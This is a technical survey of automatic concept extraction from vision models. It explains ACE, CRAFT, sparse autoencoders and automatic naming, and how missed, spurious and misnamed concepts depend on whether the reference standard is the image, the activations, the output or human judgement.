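# Failures of automatic visual concept extraction: missed concepts, spurious concepts and disagreement with human judgement

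## How concepts are extracted from a vision model

Automatic visual concept extraction is a family of methods for describing what a trained vision model represents. The model may be an image classifier, which assigns each image to a class such as "zebra" or "police van", or an image encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers that other programs can use. An extraction method takes the model and a collection of images and returns a list of visual properties, such as stripes, water or a hand, usually with a few example pictures of each. Users don't specify these properties in advance. Researchers call each property a concept. A concept can be present in an image or absent from it, and it may be an object, a part, a texture, a colour or a whole scene.

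Concepts are extracted from a vision model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes from the numbers it receives. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on images and captions together. At the chosen layer, one image yields 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, with one vector for each square of a 16-by-16 grid and one for the whole image. Reading these numbers one at a time does not help much, because a single number, or neuron, often rises for several unrelated things. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) gives the leading explanation, which is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

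The older way to explain a classifier's decision is a heatmap that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output. It shows where the important region is, but not what about that region mattered, which concept extraction tries to identify. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an astronaut on the moon whom a classifier labelled "shovel". The heatmap did not explain the mistake, but the paper's concept method pointed to "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear when they clear snow from a driveway.

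Concepts can also describe a whole class. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) studied a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They then looked through 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48. Earlier techniques could have tested for jerseys only if someone had thought to collect pictures of them.

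Most extraction methods have four steps. First, someone chooses a set of images and a layer of the model, and records the layer's activations on those images. Next, an algorithm divides the activations into unlabelled components, which can be neurons, directions or clusters of image pieces. Each component then gets a word or short phrase as its label. Finally, the method ranks the components and shows a few to a reader. Each step can introduce errors that carry over into later steps.

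### Choosing images and a layer

The probe dataset is the set of images used to find or name concepts, and choosing it reflects a view of what needs explaining. Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 random training images per class, using human labels. Fel and colleagues took the images that the model assigned to the class, including its mistakes, reasoning that correctly classified images alone would hide the model's biases and failures. Choi and Lim ignored classes at this stage and used the whole ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million images.

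Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of their classifier, Inception-V3, and reported that earlier layers group textures and colours better, while later layers group objects better. They chose a late layer, "mixed_8", as the best compromise.

### Dividing the activations

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), handles one class at a time. A simple segmentation algorithm divides each of the class's 50 images into 15, 50 and then 80 segments, so that the fine segments capture textures and the coarse ones capture parts and whole objects. ACE pads each of the roughly 7,250 resulting segments with grey to the size the classifier expects, runs it through the classifier and records the activations. The k-means algorithm then sorts the segments into 25 clusters, a number fixed in advance, according to how close their activations are to each cluster's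 centre.

A good deal of pruning follows. ACE keeps the 40 segments nearest to each centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 survive. It also drops clusters that seem too rare. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the images, or if it has more than twice as many segments as there are images; a middling cluster stays if it draws on more than a quarter of the images and has more segments than images. (These sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming, since 40 is already fewer than 50.)

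Each surviving cluster gets an importance score from an older method, TCAV, or Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) sets out the calculation. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the concept's examples from those of other images, and the direction at right angles to its boundary, v, stands for the concept. For an image x of class k, let a(x) be its activations and h the part of the network that turns activations into the score for class k. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is

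S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

which is positive if a small move of the activations towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is above zero. A score of 0.9 therefore means that the small move helps in nine images out of ten; how much it helps does not enter into the score.

CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, replaces the segments with rectangular crops. Grey padding can introduce artefacts of its own, and many current models have seen crops during training anyway. Suppose there are n crops and each gives p activations. Together they form a table A with n rows and p columns, in which no entry is negative (this holds for any layer that ends in a ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero). Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to the original:

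A ≈ UV, with no negative entries in U or V

V has r rows of p numbers, and each row is a component, represented as a direction in activation space. U has n rows of r numbers, which give the amount of each component in each crop. (Fel and colleagues write Wᵀ for V.) The algorithm chooses U and V to minimize the sum of squared differences between A and UV. Since r is far smaller than n or p, U and V cannot store a full copy of A, and the rows of V come to represent patterns that recur across many crops. Because U and V contain no negative numbers, one component cannot cancel another, and a crop's activations are approximated by a weighted sum of components. For the class "chain saw", the components looked to Fel and colleagues like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

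Some components mix several features, because a classifier's later layers merge features of the same class. When people can't interpret a component, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which produces a set of sub-concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) goes in the other direction on size and uses far more components than there are activations. It is a small separate network in two parts. Jacquier and colleagues describe the common "top-k" version, which in slightly simplified notation reads

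z = TopK(ReLU(E(x − b) + c))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is an activation vector with d entries. The encoder, a matrix E with offsets b and c, turns it into m numbers, where m is much larger than d. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and TopK does the same to all but the k largest, which gives z. The decoder D then uses z to build x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to bring x̂ close to x across the dataset. Each of the m entries of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is the pattern that the latent adds to the activations when it is active. Jacquier and colleagues used 8,192 latents and allowed 32, 64 or 128 to be active per image.

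Without the limit on active latents, a network with so many latents could restore x perfectly by passing every number straight through (one latent for its positive part, another for its negative part), and the latents would be no easier to interpret than the neurons were. With only 32 allowed to be active, good reconstruction favours latents that stand for patterns recurring across many images. The hope is that these patterns will match concepts people recognise, but nothing in the training objective refers to people.

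There is more than one way to impose the limit. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) sets the top-k version beside the earlier one, which fixes no count and instead minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The second term is the sum of all latent activations times a constant λ, so every active latent adds to the penalty. Jacquier and colleagues point out that this penalty also shrinks the activations that remain and leaves some latents dead, meaning that they never activate. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) describes a further variant in which a batch of n images shares a total of n × k active latents, so one image can use more than another. The same paper treats the choice of k as an open problem. Figures from Jacquier and colleagues suggest why. For their unmodified SAE on CLIP activations from ImageNet, raising k from 32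 to 128 increased the share of variance reconstructed from 0.775 to 0.873. It also lowered the mean monosemanticity score, which measures how alike the images that activate a latent are, from 0.498 to 0.424.

The three methods solve versions of the same problem, which *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes as approximating the table of activations by a table of amounts times a dictionary of directions. They differ in their constraints. ACE's clustering assigns each image segment to exactly one cluster, so a segment of striped fabric can count as stripes or as fabric, but not both. CRAFT allows any mixture of dictionary entries as long as no amount is negative. An SAE allows a mixture of a few entries from a very long dictionary. SAEs have become popular partly because they train in batches with standard deep learning tools, which suits very large datasets.

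### Naming the components

ACE and CRAFT show segments or crops and leave the reader to name the concept. This works for a handful of components per class but not for an SAE, which can have more than 100,000 latents (*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, 2026). Three automatic naming methods are in use.

The oldest matches components against images that people have already annotated. *Network Dissection* (2017) does this for single units of a convolutional network, the type of vision model that was then standard. Its annotated collection is Broden, which merges several older datasets. According to the longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Broden covers 1,197 classes from colours and materials to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The procedure runs every Broden image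 through the network and records where in the image the unit is active. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives the usual thresholds. Only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations count as "on", which produces a mask for each image, and the method compares this mask with the annotated region for every concept c:

IoU(c) = (pixels in both the mask and the region) / (pixels in either)

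The concept with the highest IoU (intersection over union) becomes the unit's label, a rule that *CoSy* (2024) writes as a maximum over the concepts in the dataset. The unit counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is so low that a mask and a region of 100 pixels each need to share only 8 pixels, which gives an IoU of 8/192, or about 0.042. The method can only assign labels that Broden contains, and *Network Dissection* warns that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from the dataset.

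Matching against a word list removes the need for annotated images. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that an image and a fitting caption get similar vectors. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) uses this to name neurons in any vision model. It takes a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, and builds a table with a row for each image and a column for each word. Each entry is the inner product of the image and word vectors, which is high when the word suits the image. The method then records how strongly a neuron responds to each image, averaged over positions within the image, and labels the neuron with the word whose column is most similar to these responses. The user can choose the similarity function. A longer word list adds very little computation. However, the labels depend on how well CLIP matches words to images, and the method always assigns a word, even when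 the best match is poor.

The third way does not use a list. It collects the top-activating images, on which a component responds most strongly, and has a vision-language model (one trained on images and text together) describe what they have in common. Choi and Lim used this method in ConceptScope. Their SAE had 32,768 latents. They discarded those whose activation never exceeded 0.5 on any training image, because weaker responses did not seem to show a clear concept. They also discarded those whose average activation was above 0.1, because they were active on too many images to represent a specific concept. That left 3,103 latents, a little under a tenth. For each one, they sent GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, the five top-activating images with the inactive regions blacked out, and asked for the shared concept in two or three words. Naming all 3,103 cost about 7 dollars.

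Naming a latent costs a quarter of a cent, but checking the names by hand takes so long that few people do it. One person spending a minute on each latent would need about 52 hours, and a proper check would require several people and more than five images per latent. Choi and Lim inspected examples themselves and had a second model, LLaVA-NeXT, name the latents from the same prompt, but they ran no study with people. The average similarity between the two sets of names was 0.754 by CLIP's text encoder and 0.862 by one of OpenAI's, on a scale where identical names score 1. They read this as strong agreement, but both models named each latent from the same five images, so the comparison does not test whether the name fits the other images on which the latent is active. The pairs they print also include "vehicles" against "convertible cars" and "textured" against "knitted fringe".

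The names GPT-4o gives the latents are only for human readers, and ConceptScope doesn't use them in its later calculations. Choi and Lim tested the latents more strictly than the names. On six labelled datasets, they used the training labels to find the best latent for each attribute, then measured how well it predicted that attribute on new images. The average F1, which combines the share of a latent's responses that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, was 0.72, ranging from 0.83 for objects to 0.55 for emotions. This test doesn't check GPT-4o's names, because the latents were chosen using the dataset labels.

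### Models that start from the names

In a concept bottleneck model, naming comes before dividing. The developer lists the concepts, then builds a classifier in which one layer predicts whether each concept is present and the final decision uses only those predictions. A bird classifier might predict whether an image shows a "red beak" or "webbed feet" and choose the species from those predictions. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) notes a drawback of the original design, that the training images need concept annotations.

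Models can do both parts of that work. A developer asks a language model which visual features mark each class and uses the answers as the concept list. A vision-language model such as CLIP then scores every training image against every phrase, much as *CLIP-Dissect* fills its table, and these scores replace the human annotations. The bottleneck layer learns to predict the scores, and a simple classifier on top learns to choose the class from them. Every neuron in the layer therefore has a label from the start. Whether the "turtle shell" neuron responds to turtle shells depends on how well CLIP scored that phrase, and quite possibly no person ever looked at the phrase or the scores.

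### Ranking the components and showing a few

ACE ranks its clusters by TCAV score. Fel and colleagues object that TCAV relies on gradients, which are noisy in large networks and get noisier further from the output. CRAFT instead multiplies the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered amounts, feeds them through the rest of the network and watches the output Y. The importance of component i is its total Sobol index, a quantity from the statistics of sensitivity analysis:

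S(i) = E[ variance of Y when only the multiplier of i varies ] / total variance of Y

E averages over the settings of all the other multipliers, so the index includes effects that component i has only in combination with others. In a test on more than 100,000 images, removing components in order of their Sobol indices changed the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores, as a better ranking should.

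Choi and Lim designed ConceptScope to describe the dataset more than the model. They rank latents by their mean activation over a class's images and take the top 20. For each latent, they measure how much CLIP's similarity between the image and the class name falls when they mask the region where the latent is active, and how much remains when they show only that region. In their example from the class "freight car", masking the "freight train" region lowered the similarity from 0.25 to 0.20, and showing only that region raised it to 0.27. They average the two ratios, 0.25/0.20 and 0.27/0.25, over images to get a score. They treat high-scoring concepts as targets, meaning essential to the class, and the rest as context. A context concept with an unusually high mean activation counts as a dataset bias. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on a beach.

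Readers see only a small sample of the extracted concepts and their images. Ghorbani and colleagues print four concepts per class with three random segments each, and Fel and colleagues print three with the crops that activate them most. Top-activating images show a component at its clearest and leave out its weaker responses, which may look quite different. Jacquier and colleagues include weaker responses by printing ten images each from the top, middle and bottom of a latent's activation range.

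Few of these settings follow from theory. Grobrügge and colleagues call the cluster counts used in earlier work (25 for both ACE and CRAFT) arbitrary, and *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, defaults to a different layer and 10 clusters. The table lists the settings for the three methods, with some alternatives.

| Choice | ACE | CRAFT | ConceptScope | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
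| Images | 50 training images of one class | Images the model assigns to one class | ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million images | Annotated images (Broden) |
| Layer | "mixed_8" of Inception-V3 | A late layer, then earlier ones for sub-concepts | Layer 23 of CLIP ViT-L/14 | "mixed4c" in *ConceptExplainer* |
| Pieces of image | Segments at three resolutions, padded with grey | Crops, resized | Grid squares | Whole images |
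| Division | K-means clustering | Non-negative factorisation | SAE with a penalty on activation | SAE with top-k, k from 32 to 128 |
| Number of components | 25 | 25 | 32,768 | 10 in *ConceptExplainer* |
| Pruning | 40 segments per cluster; rare clusters dropped | No separate filter | 3,103 latents kept, by two activation thresholds | |
| Naming | Left to the reader | Left to the reader | GPT-4o, from five images | Overlap with annotations; CLIP and a word list |
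| Ranking | TCAV score | Total Sobol index | Mean activation in the class, then effect of masking | |
| Illustration | Three random segments | Strongest crops | Five top-activating images | Images from the top, middle and bottom of the range |

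## What a concept is checked against

A reader who calls a list of extracted concepts incomplete, or objects to a concept on it, is comparing the list with something else. Suppose a method reports "striped wings" for a classifier of bird photographs. A researcher could check this against the photographs, the classifier's activations, its output, or what people say they see in the example images for the extracted component. These checks may well give different answers that can all be correct.

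The main failures are defined relative to a reference standard, which is whatever researchers compare the extracted concepts with. A missed concept is present by that standard, but no reported component captures it. A spurious concept is reported but absent by that standard. Neither term has a definite meaning until the standard is specified. A misnamed concept is a component that tracks something real but has a label that does not fit it.

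### Definitions of "concept" in the surveys

Surveys of the field define "concept" differently, so they don't supply a common standard. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, counts any notion that natural language can describe, provided that people could attach it as a label to an image or part of one. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, adopt the language-based definition and call it the most common one. They also quote a narrower version, in which a concept must be important for the model's decision. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, come close to the narrower version by requiring that a concept be understandable to people, shared by several samples and directly relevant to the task. If a classifier encodes striped wings but doesn't use them in its decisions,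 a list of concepts that omits them is incomplete under Schwalbe's definition, but not under the narrower one, which doesn't count them as a concept.

*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) starts from the broadest definition of a concept, any abstraction, and sorts concepts into four types. Symbolic concepts, such as a beak, are defined by people in advance. Prototypes are training images or pieces of them, such as a parrot's hooked beak. Textual concepts are phrases from a description of the class. An "unsupervised concept basis" is a cluster of similar samples that the network has learned, such as green birds. If every cluster is a concept by definition, no cluster can be spurious, but the name someone gives it can still be wrong, and so can a claim about what the model does with it.

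Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that a concept is hard to define precisely and instead list three desirable properties. Examples of a concept should mean something to people, and roughly the same thing to different people. They should look alike. The concept's presence should also be necessary for correct predictions of the class. Only people can judge whether the examples are meaningful and look alike, but necessity depends on the classifier, so a component can easily satisfy one property and fail another.

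*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines concepts separately from the extractors that detect them. A concept is a function c that gives each image x a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). An extractor e is a function that has access only to the activations. This distinction lets us state what each standard compares.

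### Four reference standards

Under the image standard, a concept is present if it is visible in the image. People check this by looking, and annotators usually label a collection's images in advance. They never label everything, so a missing label does not show that a concept is absent. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a case in which a program did the labelling. For each training image, the developers queried OWLv2, an object detector that takes text descriptions, only about the concepts listed for that image's class. The original training procedure then treated all other concepts in a vocabulary of 4,751 as absent. The paper recommends treating them as unknown, and a human audit of 453 concept-image pairs gave further evidence against assuming they were absent. A "spurious" concept may therefore be one that the annotators never looked for. Checking a concept against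 the image also provides no information about the model.

By the activation standard, a concept is there if the model's activations encode it. As before, let a(x) be the activations for image x. The usual check is a linear probe, the same kind of classifier that TCAV fits to labelled examples. With weights w and an offset β, it answers

e(a(x)) = 1 if w · a(x) + β > 0, otherwise 0

The concept passes if e(a(x)) agrees with c(x) on new images. Researchers choose how closely the two must agree. Schwalbe says only that the performance should be "sufficient", and *Mirage Probes* (2026) takes accuracy above chance as evidence that a linear probe can decode the property.

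A linear probe can fail to find information that the model does encode, because a straight boundary may not separate it. *Mirage Probes* therefore also trains a small two-layer network, and treats a gap between the network's accuracy and the linear probe's as a sign of distributed or nonlinear encoding. But a powerful enough probe can do the recognition itself. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that such a probe can extract the same features from every layer, as long as each input has distinct activations there.

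A successful probe may have detected something other than the intended feature. If every striped bird in the collection is a woodpecker, a probe for stripes may be detecting woodpeckers. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, calls it "weak decodability" when a probe works on data like its training data, because this shows only that the probe has found a signal correlated with the feature.

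Under the output standard, a concept is present if the model uses it, meaning that changing the concept changes the output. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) test this by erasing concepts. They represent each concept as a direction in the activations, and ideal erasure sets the strength along that direction to zero without changing the strength of any other concept. A concept is necessary if erasing it changes the prediction, and a set of concepts is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when all other concepts are erased.

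Erasing one concept at a time can miss a concept that the model uses. For some images of ships, Canizales and colleagues report "bay" and "countryside" as a minimal pair, meaning that the prediction changed when they erased both but not when they erased either one alone. They also warn that real erasure procedures may alter the strength of other concepts, which could be what changed the output.

The output standard can also apply to a whole list. Kůr and colleagues rebuild the activations from the reported concepts, run the rest of the model on the result, and compare its outputs with the originals. They prove that

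completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The completeness error is the smallest error any predictor could achieve from the concepts alone. The fidelity error is the model's error when it runs on the rebuilt activations, and L is the upper limit on how fast the output can change as the activations change. A small reconstruction error therefore guarantees that the list contains what is needed to reproduce the outputs. A large completeness error shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it. Neither result shows that people could understand the list.

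When human judgement is the standard, a concept is present if people recognise it. Researchers usually test this by showing people a component's images and asking what the images have in common. The answer can depend on who the people are and which images they see. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) notes that image patches can lie close together in a model's activations without forming a concept that is meaningful to people. There is a separate dispute over whether human judgement should be the standard at all.

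### Information that the model does not use

The difference between the activation and output standards matters in practice because many claims that a model "represents" something rest on a probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applied both standards to a vision transformer trained until it could count up to ten black squares and rectangles without mistakes. Like ConceptScope's CLIP encoder, the transformer keeps a vector, or token, for each patch of the image, along with a summary token from which it computes its answer.

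They then trained linear probes to read the total count from a single token. To find out which tokens affected the model's answer, they used activation patching. This meant running the model on two images with different counts, copying a token from one run into the same layer of the other, and checking whether the answer changed.

In the final layers, probes read the total from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, but copying that token into another image no longer changed the answer. This is inevitable at the very end of the network, where only the summary token feeds the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the total poorly from object tokens, yet copying one from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though the same object was already at that position. Probes could read the total from the summary token as early as the middle layers,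 but that token affected the answer only in the final layers.

Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of artificial images on one model, so we can't infer from their experiment how common such mismatches are in ordinary classifiers. It does show that a probe can detect information a model no longer uses and largely miss information it does use.

### Counting misses and false alarms

In an invented example with the image as the standard, 200 of 1,000 bird photographs show striped wings. A component labelled "striped wings" responds to 150 of the photographs, and 120 of those show striped wings.

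| | Striped wings | No striped wings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component responds | 120 | 30 (false alarms) | 150 |
| Component does not respond | 80 (misses) | 770 | 850 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the component's responses that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that it responds to. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

precision = 120 / 150 = 0.80

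recall = 120 / 200 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 0.69

Plain accuracy would flatter the component. It is right on 890 of the 1,000 photographs, but a component that never responded would be right on 800. (Precision also depends on how rare the concept is.)

The 80 misses are photographs, whereas a missed concept is a gap in the list. This component captures striped wings if the minimum F1 is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. With the higher cut-off, if no other component reaches 0.7, "striped wings" is a missed concept even though the label is on the list.

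Suppose that the 30 false alarms all show plain-winged birds in front of a striped fence. The component seems to respond to stripes of any kind, so it is misnamed. Relabelling it "stripes", without changing the component itself, raises its precision to 1.00. At least 230 photographs then contain the concept, so recall is at most 150/230, or about 0.65.

The output standard could give yet another result. If erasing the component never changed the predicted species, the report that "the classifier uses striped wings" would be spurious, even though the component's scores against the photographs would not change.

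### Cases where the standards disagree

ImageNet has a class for the tench, a freshwater fish. Zhao and colleagues studied ResNet-101, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with a tool that lets a user mark a few examples of a concept and train a small network to find more. Judging by its TCAV score, the concept "human face" was "surprisingly important" for the tench class. An earlier system, Summit, had shown that a different classifier, InceptionV1, also relied on features of people for this class. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the data rather than the architecture, because many training photographs show someone holding the fish.

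*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) offers a different kind of evidence, from a method that makes small changes to an image to push a classifier towards a chosen class. When that class was tench, fingers and even faces appeared in some of the images.

The face is visible in the photographs, a small network can find it from the activations, and the output appears to respond to it. People also have no trouble recognising a face. They are surprised that it should count in favour of a fish, but that is an objection to the classifier, and the report that it does may well be accurate. The name "human face" is less certain, because the direction behind the score, though learned from faces, may also stand for hands or for people in general, as the fingers in the altered images suggest. If so, the concept is misnamed rather than spurious.

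A model may also fail to encode a feature that people can see in the image. Classifiers usually work on a shrunken copy of a photograph, which may lose details such as a thin ring around a bird's eye. Whether a feature seems to be encoded can also depend on which layers and tokens are probed. In the early layers Huang and Chang studied, probes could hardly read the number of objects from any single token, although the squares in the image are easy for a person to count.

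Sinha and Zhang describe the reverse case, from work by Raman and colleagues on concept bottleneck models. When the researchers masked the part of an image that contained a concept, the models still gave values for the hidden concept. Judged against the image, a positive value for that concept is a false alarm. But the activations may still carry information about it, since the rest of a bird can suggest the species, and the species suggests the beak.

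Some features that a model uses may have no everyday name. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) separates textual concepts, such as "opacity" in a chest image, from visual concepts, which are meaningful features that natural language may not describe. For example, a bird classifier might rely on a fine pattern in the plumage that ornithologists have no word for. Under Schwalbe's definition, this pattern is not a concept until someone finds a description for it. A naming method with a fixed word list would give it some other word.

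The table shows when leaving such a feature off the list would count as a miss.

| Feature left off the list | Image | Activations | Output | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face in tench photographs | Missed | Missed | Probably missed | Missed |
| Eye-ring that the model does not encode | Missed | Not missed | Not missed | Missed |
| Visible feature that the model encodes but does not use | Missed | Missed | Not missed | Missed if people recognise it |
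| Feature that the model uses but nobody can name | Depends on the annotators | Missed | Missed | Not missed |

### Spurious concepts and spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training images but not in general, such as the link between people and tench. A method that correctly reports such a link has succeeded, but many papers call the feature itself a "spurious concept". *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) uses the term for graffiti in the class "freight car" and bird feeders in the class "hummingbird", which it found in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) used GPT-3.5-turbo to sort concepts into spurious and not spurious. Its prompt defined a spurious concept as one that is not a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with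 the label through dataset bias. This definition counts a correctly detected bird feeder as spurious, but not a "beak" that no component tracks.

*S²COPE* (2026) gives an example of a correct report of a spurious correlation. In a collection of skin images, coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside benign lesions. The paper's concept generator produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" without being told about the patches. Filtering on these concepts picked out the images with patches at 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall, so the report was largely right about the images, although patch labels helped to choose which groups of concepts to filter on. The patches also affected the classifier's output. Adding one to correctly classified images of malignant lesions caused errors in 74.9% of them, and retraining on the filtered data reduced this to 59.9%.

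A model may not have learned a correlation that exists in a dataset. In the Waterbirds image dataset, waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) planned to use this dataset to test whether extracted concepts separate the bird from the background. But the three models in the study, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to have learned the correlation, so the paper dropped the test for vision models as uninformative. A report that one of these models relies on water to identify waterbirds would probably have been spurious, even though the correlation exists in the photographs.

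### When a visible feature is missing from the list

A natural complaint about an extraction method is that the feature is plainly visible, the method did not report it, and so the method failed. The conclusion doesn't follow from those two premises. The first uses the image as the standard, but an extractor works from the activations. If a photograph x with striped wings and a photograph y without them have the same activations, then a(x) = a(y), so e(a(x)) = e(a(y)) for every extractor e. No method could tell them apart. The argument needs several more premises:

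1. The model encodes the feature at the chosen layer, in a form that the method can find. Otherwise the omission is an accurate report about the model. A linear probe can support this premise, though the probe had labels to tell it what to look for and the extraction method did not.
2. If the list is supposed to show what the model uses, the model uses the feature. For the Waterbirds backgrounds this was doubtful.
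3. The probe dataset has enough examples. ACE drops clusters that come from too few of its 50 images, so a feature in one striking photograph has little chance. That is a consequence of the choice of images as much as of the algorithm.
4. The feature is missing from all the components, and not just from the ones that the reader saw. ConceptScope discarded about nine tenths of its latents before naming any. The feature could also be on the list under another name, or spread over several components.
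5. The method was meant to report it. A method that promises the most important concepts for a class has not failed if it leaves out a minor one.

If all of these hold, the method did fail, and the likeliest place is the step that divides the activations into components.

In the bird example, the complaint would be that the component did not respond to 80 of the striped birds. A linear probe trained on other photographs could test the first premise. If the probe finds stripes in 70 of those 80 birds, the activations held information that the component left out. If it finds them in only 5, any linear method may have had little to extract.

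## Missed concepts

A feature can be visible in the photographs, present in the activations and decisive for the output, and an extraction method can still leave it off the list. The loss can happen when the method cuts up the images, when it fits components to the activations, when a sparse dictionary divides related concepts among its latents, when the limit on active latents takes effect, or when the method prunes and ranks its results. From the outside, all of these look the same as a model that never encoded the feature. They leave different traces, though, and most of the traces are cheap to check. (Concepts that the probe dataset never shows are a separate problem.)

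### Features that are not a piece of an image

ACE clusters segments and CRAFT factorises crops, which suits concepts such as a wheel or a patch of fur. Both can miss concepts that depend on the whole image. For example, a bird classifier might respond to the number of birds, their position in the frame, or the absence of a branch. A crop of one bird looks much the same whether the photograph shows one bird or a flock. Cutting out and enlarging the crop discards its position in the photograph, and no segment can show a branch that isn't there. Grobrügge and colleagues also point out that ACE's cropping, padding and resizing distort a segment's proportions and discard its relative size, so a distant bird and a close-up can give nearly the same input.

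Blur and lighting are less clear-cut. A piece of a blurred photograph is also blurred, but it contains grass or feathers too. Because ACE assigns each segment to only one cluster, the blurred piece may be grouped with the grass. A method that can represent a segment as a mixture of concepts can do better. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) used CRAFT to fit a dictionary of 10,000 features to the penultimate layer of ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier. When the features were grouped, one group was a "bokeh detector", bokeh being the soft blur of an out-of-focus background. Concept extraction can therefore find blur, even if clustering segments is a poor way to do it.

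A researcher can check whether cropping caused a missed concept by training a linear probe on the activations of whole photographs, labelled, for example, with the number of birds. If the probe succeeds, the model encodes number, and rerunning the extraction on whole images should show whether the cropping hid it. If probes fail at every layer, the extraction may well have been correct to omit number. The probe has to be trained on the right tokens, since in Huang and Chang's counting experiment the tokens from which a probe could read the total changed from layer to layer. Deliberately adding blur to photographs gives a cleaner test.

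### Features with little variance

CRAFT's factorisation and SAEs are both fitted to keep the squared difference between the activations and their reconstruction small. The more a feature changes the activations, the more leaving it out increases this error, regardless of how the rest of the network uses the feature.

Take two independent features, s₁ and s₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The model stores them in two activations with amplitudes 3 and 1, and the output adds a third of the first activation to the whole of the second:

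a₁ = 3s₁, a₂ = s₂

y = a₁/3 + a₂ = s₁ + s₂

The features matter equally to the output. But a₁ has variance 9 and a₂ has variance 1, so a single component along a₁ explains 90% of the variance in the activations. A method limited to one component will keep that one and drop s₂.

| s₁ | s₂ | Activations | Output | Output without the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 |
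| +1 | −1 | (3, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−3, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−3, −1) | −2 | −1 |

The reconstruction keeps 90% of the variance in the activations and half of the variance in the output. If the model assigns an image to the class whenever y is above 0.5, it picks out the images with both features. With the reconstructed activations, it picks out every image with the first feature and gets one image in four wrong. The bound that Kůr and colleagues proved still holds, but it is too loose to rule out these errors, because the output can change by about 1.05 for each unit of change in the activations and the reconstruction is off by one unit in every image.

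A second component would fix this toy case. Real models have far more features than any method has components, and the faint ones come last in the queue. An SAE with the penalty λ on its activations has a further problem. Suppose it already has a latent of length 1 pointing exactly along a feature with amplitude A. The best activation z for that latent minimises (A − z)² + λz, so

z = A − λ/2, or zero if λ is 2A or more

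With λ = 2, the latent for the strong feature shrinks from 3 to 2, and the latent for the weak one never activates.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that trained networks store equally useful features with very unequal variance. They trained a small network to report two features of lists of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were ones. The network reported both perfectly on new data. In a follow-up, *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one only about 5%.

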